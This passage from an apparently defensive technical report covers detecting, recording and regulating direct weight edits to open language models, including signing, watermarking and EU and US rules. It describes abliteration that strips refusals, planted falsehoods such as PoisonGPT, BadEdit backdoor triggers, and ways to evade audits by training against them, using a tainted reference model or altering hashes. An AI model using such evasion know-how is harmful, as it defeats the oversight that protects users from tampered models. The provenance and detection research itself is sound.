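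The method requires the weights from immediately before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing method, and lists that contain the right subject and prompt. An investigator could use a very long list, such as the titles of all Wikipedia articles, but a longer list makes it more likely that an unrelated subject will match.

F would be a harder case than any of these. Its training raises the rank of ΔW, so the rank no longer gives the number of edits. The investigator would have to pick out the part of ΔW that came from the edit and hope that training had not changed its row too much. Editors can also hide the subject. Sun and colleagues propose mixing decoy subjects into an edit as a privacy measure, which makes the real ones much harder to identify while the edit still works.

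### Naming the new answer from the edited matrix

Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope, a method that works on the edited matrix W' instead of ΔW. They put an edited matrix into the model and gave the model the same five meaningless input tokens each time. They then trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced the answer the edit had inserted. After training on 600 edited matrices, they tried the method on new ones.

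EditScope correctly named the answer inserted by ROME for 91% of new matrices on Qwen2.5-7B, 96% on Llama-3-8B and 99% on GPT2-XL. Its lowest score, 85%, was for r-ROME edits to Qwen2.5 that changed kinds of facts absent from the training set. For E, a correct result would be "Singapore", without any mention of Malaysia or capitals. A separate classifier guessed which of 30 kinds of fact an edit had changed, and was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL but only 27% on Llama-3-8B.

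Youssef and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to overfitting. ROME raises the probability of the new answer so much that the edited matrix makes the model likely to produce it even without the right question. AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant, and EditScope identified fewer than 3% of the answers AlphaEdit had inserted. On MEMIT edits, accuracy was 91% for Qwen2.5-7B but 66% for Mistral-7B.

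The contrast with the previous method shows the value of having the original weights. With them, Sun and colleagues recovered at least 93% of the subjects of AlphaEdit changes. The two tasks differ, but AlphaEdit clearly leaves a trace in ΔW that is hard to find in W' alone.

EditScope also depends on the original model for its training, though it does not use the original matrix when it examines a suspicious one. The team made its 600 training examples by editing the original model. An investigator who had that model could instead subtract its weights from those of the suspicious model. One who had only E would have to make the training edits on top of the existing edit, which might work less well. Because every training example contained an edit, EditScope learned to name an inserted answer, not to decide whether there is one.

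### Removing an edit without the original weights

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo many edits without training or the original matrix. They split the edited matrix W' into its rank-one pieces, delete the largest few and use what remains. This works when the edit is so large that it dominates the deleted pieces.

In GPT2-XL, the rows of the largest piece had a similarity of 0.98 to those of the ROME edit, so deleting that one piece restored the original next word in 87% of cases. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. The table shows the best results from deleting up to 15 pieces.

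| Model | Pieces deleted | Original next word restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 63% |

After one edit, GPT2-XL gave Glasgow as the location of the Greek army's headquarters, and deleting the pieces restored the original answer, Athens. Deletion worked less well on Qwen2.5, which still gave the inserted answer in about a quarter of the tests. In one example, it continued to name Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

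Deleting the largest pieces left Llama-3-8B's scores on six standard language tasks about the same as they had been with the edit in place, and it moved the model's predictions much closer to those of the original model.

The deletions also offer a rough way to detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations a model gave for the same passage of Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave 2.46 on average with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the test would misclassify a single matrix. It would also be hard to choose a threshold without knowing what was normal for that model.

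Edits made with other methods or in larger batches were harder to reverse. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best results were between 47% and 67%, depending on the model. For AlphaEdit, the team had to delete 475 pieces from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama-3-8B, and still restored only 81% and 64% of the original next words, respectively.

All these experiments used freshly edited models. Merging in particular could defeat the method, because it can make the edit smaller than the largest pieces of the original matrix. If an edit has size 15 and the largest original piece has size 10, deleting the largest piece removes the edit. After an equal merge with an unedited model that shares the original piece, the edit has size 7.5 and the original piece still has size 10. Deleting the largest piece would then damage the model and leave the edit in place.

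Zhong and Raghunathan got similarly mixed results when they applied WeightWatch to a model's own weights instead of the weight difference. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Testing one fact at a time

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group as EditScope, tests whether a model's answer about a particular fact was produced by an edit. It uses the last internal vector before the answer and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. A simple classifier learns to distinguish edited from unedited facts using 126 examples.

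The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were really edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier found. On GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the scores were 91% to 98% for ROME, 74% to 89% for MEMIT, 54% to 81% for MEND, and 62% to 76% for the related method MALMEN. ROME edits are easy to spot because the model's confidence in the new answer is unusually high, which is also why EditScope works.

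A classifier trained on GPT-J or GPT2-XL worked about as well on an instruction-tuned version of the same model. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, its F1 score was 97% on the original model and 95% on the tuned version. That result is encouraging because investigators will often have a different version of the model they suspect. But the researchers edited the instruction-tuned model after its training, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would recognize E's edit in F.

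The investigator also has to know the editing method and supply the facts to check. If someone already doubts the model's answer about Malaysia, looking up the capital is simpler. The classifier helps determine whether a wrong answer came from an edit or from the model's original training.

### False alarms across a whole hub

A false-positive rate of 11% is tolerable when an auditor checks a few suspicious models, but not when a hub checks every model it hosts. Suppose Hugging Face has 8,608 uncensored models, Sokhansanj's count in 2025, and the two-signal audit flags 90% of them and 11% of all other models, as it did for unfamiliar families.

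| | Text-generation models | All models on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 441,895 | 3,265,679 |
| Uncensored models flagged | 7,747 | 7,747 |
| Other models flagged | 47,662 | 358,278 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 2% |

The first column is more realistic because the audit is for language models. In that column, six out of seven flags would be wrong. The share of correct flags would be 37% if the false-positive rate were 3%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and about 8% if it were 22%, the upper end. Using the roughly 12,200 uncensored models, copies and merges that 10a Labs counted would raise the share slightly, from about 14% to 19%.

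The real false-positive rate might be higher than 11%, because the benign models in the test included no quantized copies and none with strengthened refusals. The audit may also wrongly flag merges more often than fine-tunes. With the threshold set on the whole collection, it wrongly flagged two of the nine merges and three of the 26 fine-tunes, though these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

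For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.8%. A test on 37 benign models can't establish a rate that low, because even zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of about 8%. Establishing it would take around 170 benign models with no false positives.

A hub could run a behavioural test on each flagged model, which Messenger estimates takes 30 to 60 minutes per model. Testing all 55,409 flagged text-generation models would take at least 27,700 hours of computing, which a large company could run in parallel. Hurtado likewise intends the audit as a first filter, with a flag leading to manual review rather than automatic removal.

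Knowledge edits have no equally simple second step, because nobody knows which question to ask. If the text-generation models contained 100 hidden knowledge edits, a test that found all of them with a 1% false-positive rate would still produce about 4,400 false alarms.

These figures also depend on publishers not trying to evade detection. Hurtado showed that training a model against the audit can make the model pass while it still complies with harmful requests.

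### When the reference is wrong

Every comparison with a parent model depends on having the right parent, but an honest mistake may do little harm. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the Qwen3 base model instead of the unedited chat model. The weight energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection.

A reference that already contains the edit is much worse. Hurtado audited two abliterated models with another abliterated model from the same family standing in for the clean parent, and both passed. If a publisher submits the suspicious model as its own reference, ΔW is zero and the activation ratio is exactly 1, so the model looks clean.

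An auditor can end up with such a reference even when everyone is honest, because F's page may correctly name E as its parent. The auditor has to use B as the reference instead, even though ΔW then includes the changes from every generation in between. The auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether a file called B is the model its developer released, so they need outside evidence, such as a file hash that the developer has signed.

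## Signed records of edits

If the publisher of E had recorded the edit and signed the record, nobody would have to search the weights for it. Such an audit trail needs a hash to identify each file, the publisher's signature, a log of signatures, and a statement of what the publisher did.

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a hash identifies one exact file. Similar models don't have similar hashes, so the hashes of B and E look as unrelated as those of any two files.

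A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because private keys can leak, the signing service Sigstore instead lets the publisher log in with an existing account and issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account.

A transparency log is a public list of signatures that its operator can add to but not alter without detection. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Altering an old entry would change this final hash, and anyone who had kept a copy of the earlier hash could notice.

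These tools show who published a file and when, but not how the publisher made it. The publisher has to sign a statement to record that. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes claims that a file is unaltered, claims about how someone produced it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. A signature shows who made a claim, but not whether it is true. Users have to decide which publishers to trust, and can stop trusting those who make false claims.

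### Model signing in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A program hashes all the model's files, including its settings and tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Publishers can sign with a Sigstore account, a company certificate or an ordinary key.

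Signing takes very little time. Sigstore gives figures of 2.1 seconds to sign the 14-gigabyte Falcon-7B and 1.8 seconds to check the signature.

Several large companies have adopted the format. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM supplies signatures for its Granite models, and users check these signatures with a command-line tool. Google tried a more automatic approach on its hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and shows users whether the signature is valid. There is no clear evidence that Hugging Face checks these signatures for its users.

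Developers rarely mention such measures in their reports. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open models and found no mention of provenance methods. The 16 included a Granite model and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, so the lack of a mention doesn't prove that a developer leaves its models unsigned. But users are unlikely to check a signature they don't know about.

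Requiring a valid signature would not have stopped PoisonGPT, because its publishers could have signed the model under their own account name, "EleuterAI". The check would have failed for a user who compared the signature with the correct name, EleutherAI, but passed for one who copied the misspelled name from the model's page.

A signature can also reveal only edits made after signing. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking it before every use, and notes that the guarantee holds only if the training system is trustworthy. If a hub signs models at upload, someone can edit the weights beforehand and still get a valid signature.

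### Formats for describing changes

The OpenSSF format has an optional section for extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues said support for it was still to come. The format builds on in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how people make software. An in-toto statement pairs the hashes of some files with structured content called a predicate. Developers can define new kinds of predicate, so they could define one for edit records.

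The developer ralphbean proposes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* to keep such statements separate from the model's own signature, so that other people could add security tests or audits later without invalidating it. But someone could also copy E and leave out its edit record, and E's signature would still be valid. The proposed solution is for users to require certain statements from certain signers.

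The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, also have fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 can record a model's type, training and known limitations, and link the model to its training data and ancestors. CycloneDX includes a model card and a "pedigree" section for a component's ancestors and patches. Publishers often leave such fields empty, as the completeness scores described earlier show. Even a full list of ancestors doesn't show how one model became another. A CycloneDX patch entry can include the change itself, but its designers had source code in mind, and there seems to be no agreed way to use it for a weight matrix.

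Sharif has proposed a chain of signed statements that would cover training data, weights, fine-tuning and quantization. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards and accepts such drafts from anyone.

### A worked edit record for E

No existing standard appears to cover direct weight edits. The following record is therefore a possible design, not a description of current practice. It assumes that B has the same shape as Llama-3.1-8B and that E's publisher changed one matrix:

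```
Parent    SHA-256 hash of B
Matrix    layer 5, second feed-forward matrix, 4,096 × 14,336
Column    4,096 numbers
Row       14,336 numbers
Format    bfloat16 (two bytes per number)
Rule      multiply and add in 32-bit arithmetic,
          then round once to bfloat16
Child     SHA-256 hash of E
Signer    the publisher of E
```

The column and row together contain 18,432 numbers, which take up about 37 kilobytes. The edited matrix takes up 117 megabytes, and the whole model about 16 gigabytes.

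Anyone with a copy of B can check the record:

1. Hash B and compare the result with the parent hash, and with a hash signed by B's developer.
2. Multiply the column by the row and add the product to the named matrix.
3. Hash the resulting model and compare it with the child hash.

If the hashes match, E's weights are exactly B's weights plus this edit. The publisher can't have left out a second edit, because it would have changed the hash. An ordinary signed description doesn't guarantee this. But readers can't tell from the record what the edit does. If the publisher labelled it "corrects the capital of Malaysia" and the edit changed the answer to Singapore, someone would have to run the model to find out.

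The record also has to specify what goes into the hash. Two programs can save the same weights with different headers or split them across files differently, which changes the file hashes. One solution is to hash the matrices in a fixed order. The settings, tokenizer and prompt template need hashes too, because they can change a model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Fafuła's first results for the abliterated Gemma were unusable because of an outdated template.

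### Why rounding and order matter

Any difference in rounding makes the final hash useless. Suppose a number format keeps three significant digits, an entry in B is 1.23, and the edit adds 0.0714 × 0.0700 = 0.004998 to it. Rounding only the final sum gives 1.23, but rounding the product to 0.00500 first gives a sum of 1.235, which rounds to 1.24, so the two hashes don't match.

- Rounding only at the end gives 1.234998, which becomes 1.23.
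- Rounding the product first gives 0.00500. The sum is then 1.235, which becomes 1.24.

If this happens to even one of the matrix's 58.7 million entries, the hashes won't match. The publisher should also round the column and row to the format in the record before making E. Otherwise E will depend on digits that the record doesn't contain.

The order of several edits can matter for the same reason. If two edits each add 0.004 to the entry and the editor saves the model after each, the entry rounds back to 1.23 both times. If the editor adds both before saving, the entry rounds to 1.24.

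Abliteration needs a slightly longer record, containing the refusal direction r and the row rᵀW for each edited matrix W. In principle, anyone can calculate these rows from r and B, but each number in a row is a sum of 4,096 products, and two processors that add them in different orders can get slightly different totals. For the attention output and second feed-forward matrices in all 32 layers, r and the 64 rows would take up about 1.2 megabytes.

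When a batch of knowledge edits needs more than about 3,200 column-and-row pairs for one matrix, storing the edited matrix itself takes less space than storing the pairs.

The same approach works for two later steps in the example chain. A record for M would list the hashes of F and G, their equal shares and the rounding rule. If M's publisher had used DARE, which makes random choices, the record would also need the starting number for the random generator. A record for Q would name the quantization method, the exact version of the software and any sample text it used. With these details, others could rebuild M from F and G, and Q from M. They could not rebuild F from E this way, because fine-tuning has no comparably short recipe.

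### Checking a fine-tune

F's publisher could sign a statement that names E, the training data and the settings. But if the publisher had also made an undisclosed edit, nobody could detect it by comparing hashes. Repeating the training might not reveal it either, because different processors round differently and the final weights would probably not match exactly even without that edit. Researchers have proposed several ways to check the training itself.

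One approach is to save evidence during training and check samples of it later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks, and secure hardware reruns them and checks the results against the saved numbers. This hardware isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a report on which code it ran.

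Another approach makes secure hardware part of the training system. In *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), the hardware signs a record of every step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. Each record also contains the hash of the previous record, so a user can follow the chain back from a finished model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses one to link a model's weight differences to a dataset that an authority has signed, without revealing either. This avoids the computation needed to prove every training step.

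| System | Models tested | Time added to training | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | Llama-3.1-8B | 18% to 36% | 131 to 201 gigabytes stored per 2,048 examples; 21 to 76 seconds to check one block |
| AFTUNE | Qwen3-14B | 11% to 28% | 179 to 304 gigabytes stored per 2,048 examples; 30 to 122 seconds to check one block |
| Atlas | BERT and small models that rank search results | Under 8% | Not reported in detail |
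| ZKPROV | Llama-3.1-8B | None reported | 1.5 or 122 seconds to make a proof; 1.1 or 1.5 seconds to check it |

Storage is the main difficulty with AFTUNE. At the lowest rate for Llama, training on 100,000 examples would produce more than six terabytes of evidence. Checking only a sample also works poorly against small edits. If a dishonest provider tampers with k blocks and the client checks a share p of them, the chance of catching the provider is roughly:

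```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Skipping half the training steps affects so many blocks that checking 5% of them catches it 99.3% of the time. A rank-one edit to one matrix might affect a single block, in which case checking 10% of the blocks would catch it only 10% of the time. To be sure of finding such an edit, the client would have to check every block.

Once a check covers the right block, a meaningful edit should be easy to detect. The rerun never matches exactly because of rounding, but Jin and colleagues found that successful attacks changed the weights by several orders of magnitude more than the rounding error. One of the attacks they tested, BadEdit, plants a hidden trigger by editing weights directly.

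Atlas has the lowest reported overhead, but Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on small models and call those tests preliminary. They also note that graphics processors have limited support for this kind of security. Both systems depend on equipment that someone who fine-tunes a model at home is unlikely to have.

ZKPROV's speed is hard to judge from the paper. One table gives 1.5 seconds to make a proof for a 32-layer model, and another gives 122 seconds for ZKPROV without explaining the difference. The paper also reports the same times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, which suggests a copying error.

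A bigger problem is that ZKPROV probably wouldn't reveal a hidden edit. Its equations check that ΔW is the difference between two models and that someone combined ΔW correctly with numbers derived from the dataset's signed record. Both checks would still pass if ΔW included an edit unrelated to the dataset. Ruling out such an edit would require a proof of the training itself, which Casper and colleagues think would take far too much computation for large models. According to Jin and colleagues, proving that a 13-billion-weight model produced even one token correctly can take up to 15 minutes.

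### Marks that accumulate in the weights

Signed records are separate from the weights, so they can get lost when people copy a model. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights themselves. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) introduces a watermarking method that lets each contributor to a chain of models add their own mark without erasing earlier ones.

The contributor's private key selects groups of weights and gives every weight in them a plus or minus sign. Each group stores one bit, which is 1 if the signed sum of its weights is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group has four weights:

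```
Signs from the key        +      −      +      −
Original weights         0.20   0.50   0.10   0.30    signed sum −0.5
Marked weights           0.45   0.25   0.35   0.05    signed sum +0.5
```

To change the bit from 0 to 1, the program moves each weight by 0.25 in the direction of its sign. Real groups are much larger, so the changes to individual weights can be far smaller. The program also repeats each bit in several matrices and combines the results when reading it. Someone can look for a mark using only the final model and that contributor's key, without the original model.

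The marks lasted well in tests on three OPT models, which have between 125 million and 1.3 billion weights:

- Four contributors added 32-bit marks one at a time, with a round of full fine-tuning between one mark and the next. The first mark went through all three rounds, the second through two and the third through one, and all of them remained fully readable.
- The marks also survived LoRA and rounding to 8 bits without errors. After rounding to 4 bits, more than 90% of each mark's bits were still correct.
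- Removing 40% of the weights at random did no damage, but removing 60% left one mark with 84% of its bits correct.
- Fine-tuning with very large steps reduced the share of correct bits to 78%.
- In a separate test, all 12 marks in one model were readable.

Adding the marks had little effect on ability. The smallest model's average score on three standard tests was 47.5% before the first mark and 47.3% after three fine-tunes and four marks.

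False matches can become a problem with a 32-bit mark when many people claim to have contributed. Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 75% of the bits match. They tested 200 claims with wrong keys and accepted one. Random guessing would succeed about 0.35% of the time, so checking 1,000 unrelated keys would produce three or four false matches. Longer marks would reduce this risk, and a 512-bit mark was also fully readable.

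The team didn't test merging, which could do more damage. In an equal merge of the marked model with an unmarked relative, each signed sum is the average of the two parents' sums. In the example above, +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, and the bit becomes unreadable. Bits that already had the right value before marking would be more likely to survive. So M might keep only part of a mark added to F.

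Adding a mark is a direct weight edit, so a complete edit record would have to include it. The mark can show that someone contributed to a model at some point, but not what they changed or the order in which contributors made their changes. It also works only if contributors choose to add it.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to signing is that a signature shows who published a file but not whether the description is complete. This is true of most signed statements, including one for F, but it is less of a problem for direct edits, merges and quantization because other people can recompute the result. An editor could still avoid this stricter check by editing a model, training it briefly and describing the whole change as fine-tuning. Users could reasonably trust such a statement less than a record they can recompute.

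Editors with something to hide won't sign an honest record, whatever its format. A company can refuse to run models without records, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends that users set rules of this kind. But a missing record is weak evidence of a hidden edit as long as most honest publishers don't provide records either. At first, a strict rule would mainly exclude hobbyists' models and older ones. A missing record would be stronger evidence if editing and merging software created records automatically.

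Signing can also expose people who publish anonymously. A Sigstore signature made with an email account permanently records the address in a public log. The OpenSSF format also allows ordinary keys, so someone could sign all their models with the same key without giving a name, and users could recognize their later work. However, a dishonest publisher could abandon a key with a bad reputation and create another in seconds.

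A full record can be dangerous because it is a compact copy of the edit. Anyone with B and the 1.2-megabyte record of an abliteration could recreate the abliterated model. While E is public, the record adds little risk, since anyone can download E or subtract B from it. The record adds more risk if a hub later removes E.

Privacy edits raise a similar problem. If a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number, the record contains the same row and column that Sun and colleagues used to identify the subjects of edits.

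One solution is to publish only a hash of the column and row and give the numbers to an auditor. The publisher couldn't later substitute a different edit without changing the hash. But the public would have to trust the auditor's account of the edit, and hiding the record wouldn't protect the phone number's owner if both versions of the model were already available.

Millions of existing models have no records, and a signature added today can't prove what happened before it. But anyone who has both B and E can still reconstruct a record by calculating the difference between their weights and identifying the column and row, then sign it as a third party. The recovered numbers might not reproduce E exactly, because rounding has already changed some entries, but the record could include a list of corrections. This method wouldn't work for F if E were no longer available.

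### Willing and unwilling publishers

Publishers who want to disclose their edits already have most of the technology they need. They can hash and sign a model in seconds, and a rank-one edit fits in a file smaller than many photographs. They still lack a shared format for the records and software to write and check them. With a complete set of records, a user could follow the hashes from Q to M, F and E and find the edit, even if Q's publisher had never heard of E.

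A publisher who does not want an edit traced can easily break this trail. Changing one weight in E changes its hash, so a search for the old hash will not find the altered copy. The publisher can then upload that copy with no record or a false one. Detecting this still depends on the ancestry and detection tests described earlier, which can be wrong.

Records from honest publishers would make those tests more reliable. If B's developer signed B's hash at release, an investigator could confirm that a reference copy was genuine and avoid comparing F with a parent that already contained the edit. If publishers also recorded their edits, the investigator could subtract those edits from the weight difference and examine what remained.

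## Laws, licences and hub rules on disclosing edits

Few rules require E's publisher to disclose the edit. AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly place duties on companies that train large models, and Hugging Face's fields for a model's ancestry are optional. B's licence may require a notice, as some common licences do when anyone changes the files, but the notice doesn't have to describe the change.

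### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organization that develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act recognizes that modifying a model can create a new one, but doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider.

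The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the trade site PPC Land (2025) reproduces, treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for most general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, a class meant for the most capable models.

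Direct edits fall far below this threshold. Suppose B is Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token in training, and two when a model only reads text. By this rule, training B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

| Change to B | Estimated operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
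| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens, as for Vicuna | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 14,000 |
| MEMIT's preparation on 44 million tokens | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 340,000 |
| Measuring a refusal direction on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 150 million |
| Averaging two models of this size | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 15 trillion |

The remaining steps of a knowledge edit or an abliteration add little to these figures. It's also doubtful whether solving an equation for ΔW counts as training.

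Even heavy fine-tuning can stay under the limit of a third of the original model's training compute. If the model's size doesn't change, that means about a third of its training tokens. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on two trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on about 670 billion more to reach the limit. If another company had made CodeLlama, its further 500 billion tokens would have fallen short of that.

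The Commission set its threshold in computing because it expects a modification on that scale to change a model significantly. That is a reasonable guess for training, where more data takes more computing, but not for abliteration, which can remove most of a model's refusals with very little computing.

### Whether changed risk is enough

The wording leaves room for a second test. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. On that reading, someone who abliterated a model with systemic risk might become its provider, however little computing power they used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, describing modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power. The guidelines aren't legally binding,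 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The case against counting abliteration is fairly strong for a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and abliteration leaves capabilities mostly unchanged. The Commission also doesn't let a provider escape the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, so removing safeguards presumably can't put a model in that class. The best argument for counting abliteration is that it deliberately removes a protection the original provider relied on. The answer is less clear for an open model already in the class, because the edit could increase a risk that the law already recognizes. E's false claim about Malaysia would not meet either version of the test.

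If E's publisher did become a provider, its duties would cover only the modification, so its documentation could look much like the edit record described earlier. However, the Act exempts open-source providers from the documentation duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, unless the model has systemic risk. E's publisher would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but a direct edit may have no training data to summarize. And someone who shares a model outside any commercial activity isn't placing it on the market in the first place.

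The duty would not apply to F, M or Q either, for the same reasons. It also does not pass to Hugging Face, because the Commission treats the person who uploads a model, not the hub, as its provider.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must document a change too small to create a new provider. The law firm thinks the responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. In the example, that is B's developer, who may not know that E exists.

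A company further down the chain can become a model's provider without meeting the computing test in one way. If the developer clearly excludes the EU when releasing the model, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market counts as its provider. Such a company would have good reason to ask where Q came from.

Later changes don't seem to have closed the gap. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned some uses, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for people who modify models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The answers link a modifier's duties to how much the model was changed and to control over the resulting system, but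 CADE's summary gives no new threshold.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests went to providers, and B's developer is currently the only provider in the example chain. The Commission has kept the option to change its approach as people use more computing to modify models, but a lower computing threshold would still miss direct edits unless it were almost zero.

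### American law and Chinese models

There appears to be no general federal duty to disclose changes to an open model's weights, and the same is usually true elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

California is one of them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 140 times what B took. The total includes any earlier training and later modifications by the same developer. Someone who makes a small edit to another company's huge model isn't covered, because they haven't used that much computing.

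A second California law, AB 2013, covers smaller publishers. Since January 2026, anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use has had to publish a summary of its training data, even if the system is free. F's publisher might have to describe the examples used for fine-tuning. E's publisher might also count as having substantially modified B, but the required summary covers training data, so it could be accurate and still leave out the edit. It's unclear how far the law applies to weights that a hobbyist uploads.

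Another kind of rule would make a model's lineage matter legally. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs' examples of American companies using such models included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

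Officials applying such a ban would have to decide what makes a model Chinese. If B were a Qwen model and F's publisher were an American company, the name and address on F's page would suggest an American model, but nearly all of its weights would come from Alibaba. Officials would face the same question with NVIDIA's Qwen-based Nemotron models. M would be even harder to classify if only one of its parents had Chinese ancestry, because the rule would have to set a minimum Chinese share or count any Chinese ancestor as disqualifying. A model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers would have no Chinese weights.

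Contractors could check some of this with the ancestry tests described earlier, so a ban based on origin would be easier to enforce than a duty to disclose edits. But it would be a poor substitute, because a contractor could trace Q to an American B and approve Q even though it still contains the false fact. Of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted, 57% derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones, so the ban would not cover most of them.

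### What licences require

A licence can reach people whom AI laws don't, because it applies to anyone who redistributes the model. The main open-model licences differ in what they ask of someone who publishes a derivative:

| Licence | Examples | Credit to the parent | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, Mistral-7B, GPT-J | Keep existing copyright and attribution notices | Yes, on every changed file |
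| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright notice | No |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.1 | Start the new model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama" | No |
| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 2 and 3 | Include a notice that refers to the Gemma terms | Yes, on every changed file |

If B is under Apache 2.0, the publishers of E, F, M and Q must all mark the files they changed. This is the only rule covered here that clearly requires something from each of them. But "modified from the original" would be enough for E and just as accurate for F. The licence doesn't require the publisher to name the method, the matrix or the purpose. GPT-J is under Apache 2.0, so PoisonGPT's publishers could have met this requirement without mentioning that their edit concerned the moon landing.

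The Llama licence is better for tracing ancestry because it requires the family name in the derivative's name, which people can still see when someone copies the model to another site. However, "Llama" identifies only the family, so F could comply fully without mentioning E.

Licence terms also change or disappear as models are modified and republished. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a different licence on about 15% of derivatives, and many models declare no licence. If F's page lists the wrong licence, M's publisher may honestly believe that no notice is needed.

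Enforcement usually falls to B's developer, who has little reason to pursue a hobbyist over a missing sentence. It's also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are the output of an automatic process. If it doesn't, the developer might have to rely on contract law, and a contract is harder to enforce against someone who got the model from a third party and never accepted the terms.

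Developers could write a stricter licence that required an edit record. To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, though, the licence must let anyone modify the model freely, with few conditions beyond attribution and sharing under similar terms. Requiring a short notice like Apache's should be compatible with the exemption, but requiring people to publish every changed weight might not be.

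### Hugging Face's rules and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face can set conditions that no licence or law imposes, because it controls what appears on its site. Its content policy prohibits intentionally deceptive material. Hugging Face could act on a planted falsehood like E's under that policy if somebody found it, and it did disable PoisonGPT. But the policy addresses harmful content and behaviour, and doesn't require publishers to describe how they changed a model's weights. The hub lists thousands of abliterated models, so it evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

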